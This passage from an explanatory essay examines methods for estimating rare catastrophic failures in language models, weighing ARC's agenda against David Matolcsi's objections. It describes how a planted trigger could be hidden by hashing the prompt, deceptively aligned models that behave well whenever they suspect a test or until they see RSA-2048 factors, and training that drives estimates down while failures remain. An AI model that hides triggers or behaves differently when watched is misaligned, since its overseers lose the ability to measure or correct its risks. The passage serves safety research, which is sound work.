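The toxicity score was a poor guide for the program because a story's first words are weak evidence of whether it will turn toxic. Grouping by score rarely returned zero, but its estimates varied so much that direct sampling would have been more accurate. The model's activations were a better guide early in a story, but the best version shown was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The direct estimate is based on about 13 toxic stories, so its error is about 28%, which is too large to confirm the small differences between the better methods' averages.

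Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful responses had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to measure directly. No one has yet tested whether activations give early warning of a one-in-a-billion response.

### A trigger and a hash

A planted trigger is a string that someone has trained a model to respond to in a special way. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt is one exact sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A prompt of five random tokens then triggers the misbehaviour with probability 50,000⁻⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

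If each correct token in order raises the score, splitting can reach the trigger in five steps, each with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Five million runs per step would give about a hundred successes at each step, so 25 million runs would estimate the probability with an error of about 22%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10²⁵ runs for an error of 10%. Someone who only wanted to find the trigger could try every token in each position in turn, which takes at most 250,000 runs.

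Now suppose the score doesn't change until all five tokens are right. Each failed attempt rules out only one sequence, and at a billion attempts per second, trying them all would take about ten million years. Splitting would return zero, as it would for a model with no trigger. Intermediate cases are also hard. If the score first changes when two tokens are right, that step has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a single success takes 2.5 billion runs on average.

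Search is just as hopeless in the SHA-256 example from Wu and Hilton, yet treating the output as random gives the right probability. This works because the function as a whole spreads its outputs almost evenly, so no hash is much more likely than another. Cryptographers designed it to do that and have tested it extensively.

No such symmetry applies to the model with the trigger. Its output is harmless on almost every input, which is equally consistent with no trigger, a five-token trigger, or a three-token trigger with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. To calculate the trigger's probability, the analyst has to know that the model compares its input with a stored sequence and how long that sequence is. The specific tokens don't matter, because every five-token sequence has the same probability.

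That knowledge might come from the activations. If the network checks each token separately before combining the results, some activation changes with each correct token even though the output doesn't. A score based on those activations would restore the five easy steps, but the analyst would first have to find them among thousands of others. A careful attacker could prevent this by having the network hash the prompt and compare the result with a stored hash, so that the network contains no sign of which tokens are right.

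### A known input distribution

Importance sampling requires the true probability of each sample it draws, at least up to a constant. This probability is available when the prompt is fixed and only the response is random, as in the experiments of Angell and colleagues. When the prompts are random too, the analyst has to supply a distribution for them.

Real text does not resemble the mostly independent tokens that Wu and Hilton used. They suggest generating the inputs with a separate language model, since it would also give the probability of each one. But those probabilities may be wrong for rare prompts, just as a fitted load distribution may be wrong for rare loads. One test is to repeat the estimate with several distributions that fit the available prompts about equally well. If the estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the distribution isn't known well enough.

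Attackers make this worse, because whoever planted the five-token trigger can type it at any time, even though its probability among random prompts is 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025, raised a related objection later that year in a series of posts about obstacles to ARC's plans. ARC recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He imagines a model that causes a catastrophe when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. As in ARC's own example of three conditions, multiplying the separate probabilities gives far too low an estimate if the properties tend to occur together. But in Matolcsi's example the correlation comes from what people write, so even a perfect analysis of the network might not find it.

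The Alignment Research Center aims for an estimator that has as much information about the input distribution as the model's weights contain. If the weights encode from training that unkind prompts are often untrue, the estimator should use that. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but points out that the weights may contain no information about how often ordinary users will trigger some odd misbehaviour, in which case an estimate limited to the information in the weights can't predict how often it will happen.

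### A system that can be run to correct a coarse model

Anyone with the weights can run a neural network, so importance sampling can correct a poor guess about how it fails, as Angell and colleagues did with their steered model. An analyst can test whether this correction is possible by checking that the real system could also produce every failure the coarse model produces.

Models of activations can fail this test, because an extreme activation may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend combining estimates from these models with tests on real inputs. For each extreme activation, an analyst could search for a text that produces something close to it and run the network on that text. If the search finds nothing, such a text might still exist but be hard to find.

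The Alignment Research Center describes this as a dilemma. Suppose a network checks its own activations for contradictions and raises an alarm if it finds one. Real inputs never produce contradictions, so the alarm never sounds. A fitted distribution that includes impossible activations will predict alarms anyway. A distribution restricted to possible activations avoids this mistake, but it can give a failure positive probability only if it includes activations from an input that really fails. The purpose of modelling activations was to avoid having to find such an input.

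ARC illustrates the second half of the dilemma with a function that is equally likely to be 0 for all N inputs or to be 1 for exactly one of them. If nobody can tell which, 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate of the average output. A method restricted to possible activations would usually have to give an estimate of 0. ARC suggests keeping only summary quantities, such as means and covariances, even if no single distribution could produce them all.

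Running the system is also harder when it acts outside the computer. If a model can search the web, its behaviour depends on what it finds there. Matolcsi points out that an estimate would then have to cover the contents of the internet as well as the neural network.

### Failures selected to escape the estimator

A network's remaining failures depend on which failures its developers were able to find and remove. By contrast, a physicist's choice of cluster size as the coarse variable does not change how a supercooled liquid crystallises, and an engineer's load model does not change the wind.

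Suppose a model fails with probability 10⁻⁵, and an estimator can detect failures that make up 90% of this. Its estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ is nearly right. If training then removes every failure the estimator can detect, the estimate falls to zero while the true probability is still 10⁻⁶. The estimator now misses every remaining failure, even though it did well in every test before training. Repairs to ordinary software also leave behind the faults that are harder to find, but software testers usually don't adjust billions of parameters to improve the test results.

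Developers could also use the estimate to choose or train a model. Suppose they train 1,000 models that all have a true failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the estimator's typical error is a factor of ten in either direction. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest estimate will be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a thousand times too low. If the true probabilities also vary by a typical factor of ten, the model with the lowest estimate will be about 200 times safer than a typical one, but its estimate will make it appear about 38,000 times safer.

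Training against an estimate can exploit its errors more directly. Suppose a model fails when two activations are both high, and the estimator multiplies their separate probabilities. At first each is high on 1% of inputs, so the estimate is 10⁻⁴, but both are high on only one input in a million. Training then makes each activation high only on the inputs where both were already high. The estimate falls to 10⁻¹², but the model still fails on one input in a million. The estimate has gone from a hundred times too high to a million times too low, so an estimator that overestimated before training can underestimate once training minimises its estimate.

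Structural engineers have a milder version of this problem. An engineer who searches for the cheapest design that meets a calculated safety target tends to choose one whose risk the calculation understates. But a designer usually adjusts far fewer quantities than network training does, and building codes limit which designs are allowed.

Developers can test for selection by keeping a second estimator that works differently out of training. If both estimates fall by similar amounts, the improvement is probably real. Developers can also plant failures of known probability in the finished model and see whether the estimator detects them. This second test gives weaker evidence, because the planted failures have not been through the training that removed the easily detected ones.

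The selection may even be deliberate. The Alignment Research Center worries about deceptively aligned models, which have harmful aims but behave well whenever they suspect a test. Such a model would avoid failing on the inputs its developers are most likely to try.

Matolcsi is more optimistic about using estimates as a training signal than as real probabilities. In his version, an attacker would look for distributions of inputs on which the estimated risk is high, and training would push the estimate down. He expects realistic distributions of this kind to be very hard to find. He also warns that unless the estimator is very reliable, training would lower the estimate without reducing the actual risk.

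### Whether rough estimates are enough

Matolcsi's main objection is that accurate estimation may be impossible. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a particular threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways.

If a model's probabilities are published, the analyst can estimate the probability in this example even if no sampled response contains the threat. The analyst samples ordinary responses and, at every point where adding the threat would bring the response to at least a hundred words, has the model compute the probability of writing the threat next and then ending the response. Summing these probabilities within each response and averaging the sums over responses gives an unbiased estimate.

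The difficulty is variance. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a violent story, and such a story ends with the threat with probability 10⁻⁴, while any other response does so with probability 10⁻¹². The true probability is about 10⁻⁸. A thousand samples would usually include no violent story and give an estimate of 10⁻¹², 10,000 times too low. Matolcsi is therefore right that the many routes matter, but the analyst only needs to find the kinds of story that contribute most to the probability.

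The Alignment Research Center replies that rough estimates may be enough, because a catastrophe is too complicated for a model to cause by accident. Suppose a harmless model would cause one with probability 10⁻³⁰, and a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity on one in 10¹² inputs. Even if each estimate is off by a factor of up to a million, the estimate for the harmless model will be at most 10⁻²⁴ and the estimate for the deceptive model at least 10⁻¹⁸.

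This works only if the estimator's errors are smaller than the gap. In ARC's example of 20 features, overlooking one common cause made the estimate wrong by 34 orders of magnitude, more than enough to hide a deceptive model. ARC hopes that a decision to cause harm would be a common cause large enough for an estimator to find in the network's structure. No experiment has tested this on a model that decides to cause harm.

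ARC acknowledges that false alarms from the catastrophe detector could also hide the gap. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

A deceptive model could also behave well until it receives a signal that its developers cannot produce. Matolcsi recalls an example from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, in which the signal is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factorised. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. A random guess at one of them would be right with probability around 10⁻³⁰⁸, far below any plausible accident rate, so the deceptive model would look as safe as a harmless one. Once somebody publishes the factors, they could appear in the model's input at any time. ARC recognises this kind of case and hopes to deal with it by using whatever information the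 model itself contains about its future inputs. Matolcsi says he never worked out exactly what this would mean during his year at ARC.

The argument for rough estimates is therefore strongest for a deceptive model that sometimes misclassifies a test as real use, and weak for one that misbehaves only when its input contains proof that it is not in a test.

### Whether complexity rules out good estimates

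The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Its example is a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The formula is made of clauses, each listing three conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false or x₄ is true", and an input satisfies the formula if it meets at least one condition in every clause. For large formulas, even approximating the share of inputs that do so is probably infeasible in the worst case.

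We can still make a reasonable guess at the share of inputs that satisfy every clause. A random input satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so the guess for C clauses is (7/8)ᶜ. In ARC's small example, with three clauses and five variables, the guess is 67% and the true share is 62.5% (20 of 32 inputs).

The guess gets worse when clauses share a variable. Suppose 20 clauses all include "x₁ is true" and share no other variable. Multiplying their probabilities gives (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. But whenever x₁ is true, every clause holds, so the true probability is just over 50%. An analyst who notices the shared variable can correct the guess by treating the two values of x₁ separately. ARC hopes to correct its estimates for networks in the same way.

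For formulas chosen at random, (7/8)ᶜ is exactly right on average, but it can be far off for a particular formula. With 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, (7/8)ᶜ is about 10⁻⁵⁸, which corresponds to an average of about 160 satisfying inputs per formula. Nearly all random formulas of this size have none, and the average comes from a few that have very many. An estimate for a model could likewise be right on average over a class of models and badly wrong for the one a company is about to release.

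ARC's proposal allows for differences between a trained model and a random network. ARC argues that training is a feasible computation that had access to whatever makes the model different. The second program that ARC proposes to run alongside training might therefore collect the same information. The NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, which training may never produce.

This argument fairly answers the claim that complexity theory rules out useful estimates, but it doesn't show that a method exists. Training uses information to improve performance on the training examples, and never has to calculate how often the model will fail on other inputs. The information was available, but turning it into a probability may still be infeasible.

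How much information was available also depends on how the failure arose. If an attacker planted the five-token trigger by adding examples to the training data, a process that followed the training would have encountered those tokens. If the attacker edited the weights after training, the training record would not include the trigger. Anyone who has only the weights of a downloaded model lacks that record altogether.

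The evidence for ARC's approach is stronger now than when Matolcsi wrote, because Wu and colleagues have since beaten sampling on random networks. But nobody has yet done this on a trained network, where his objections apply. By his account, researchers at ARC usually gave their most ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success, and he thought the chance was much lower.
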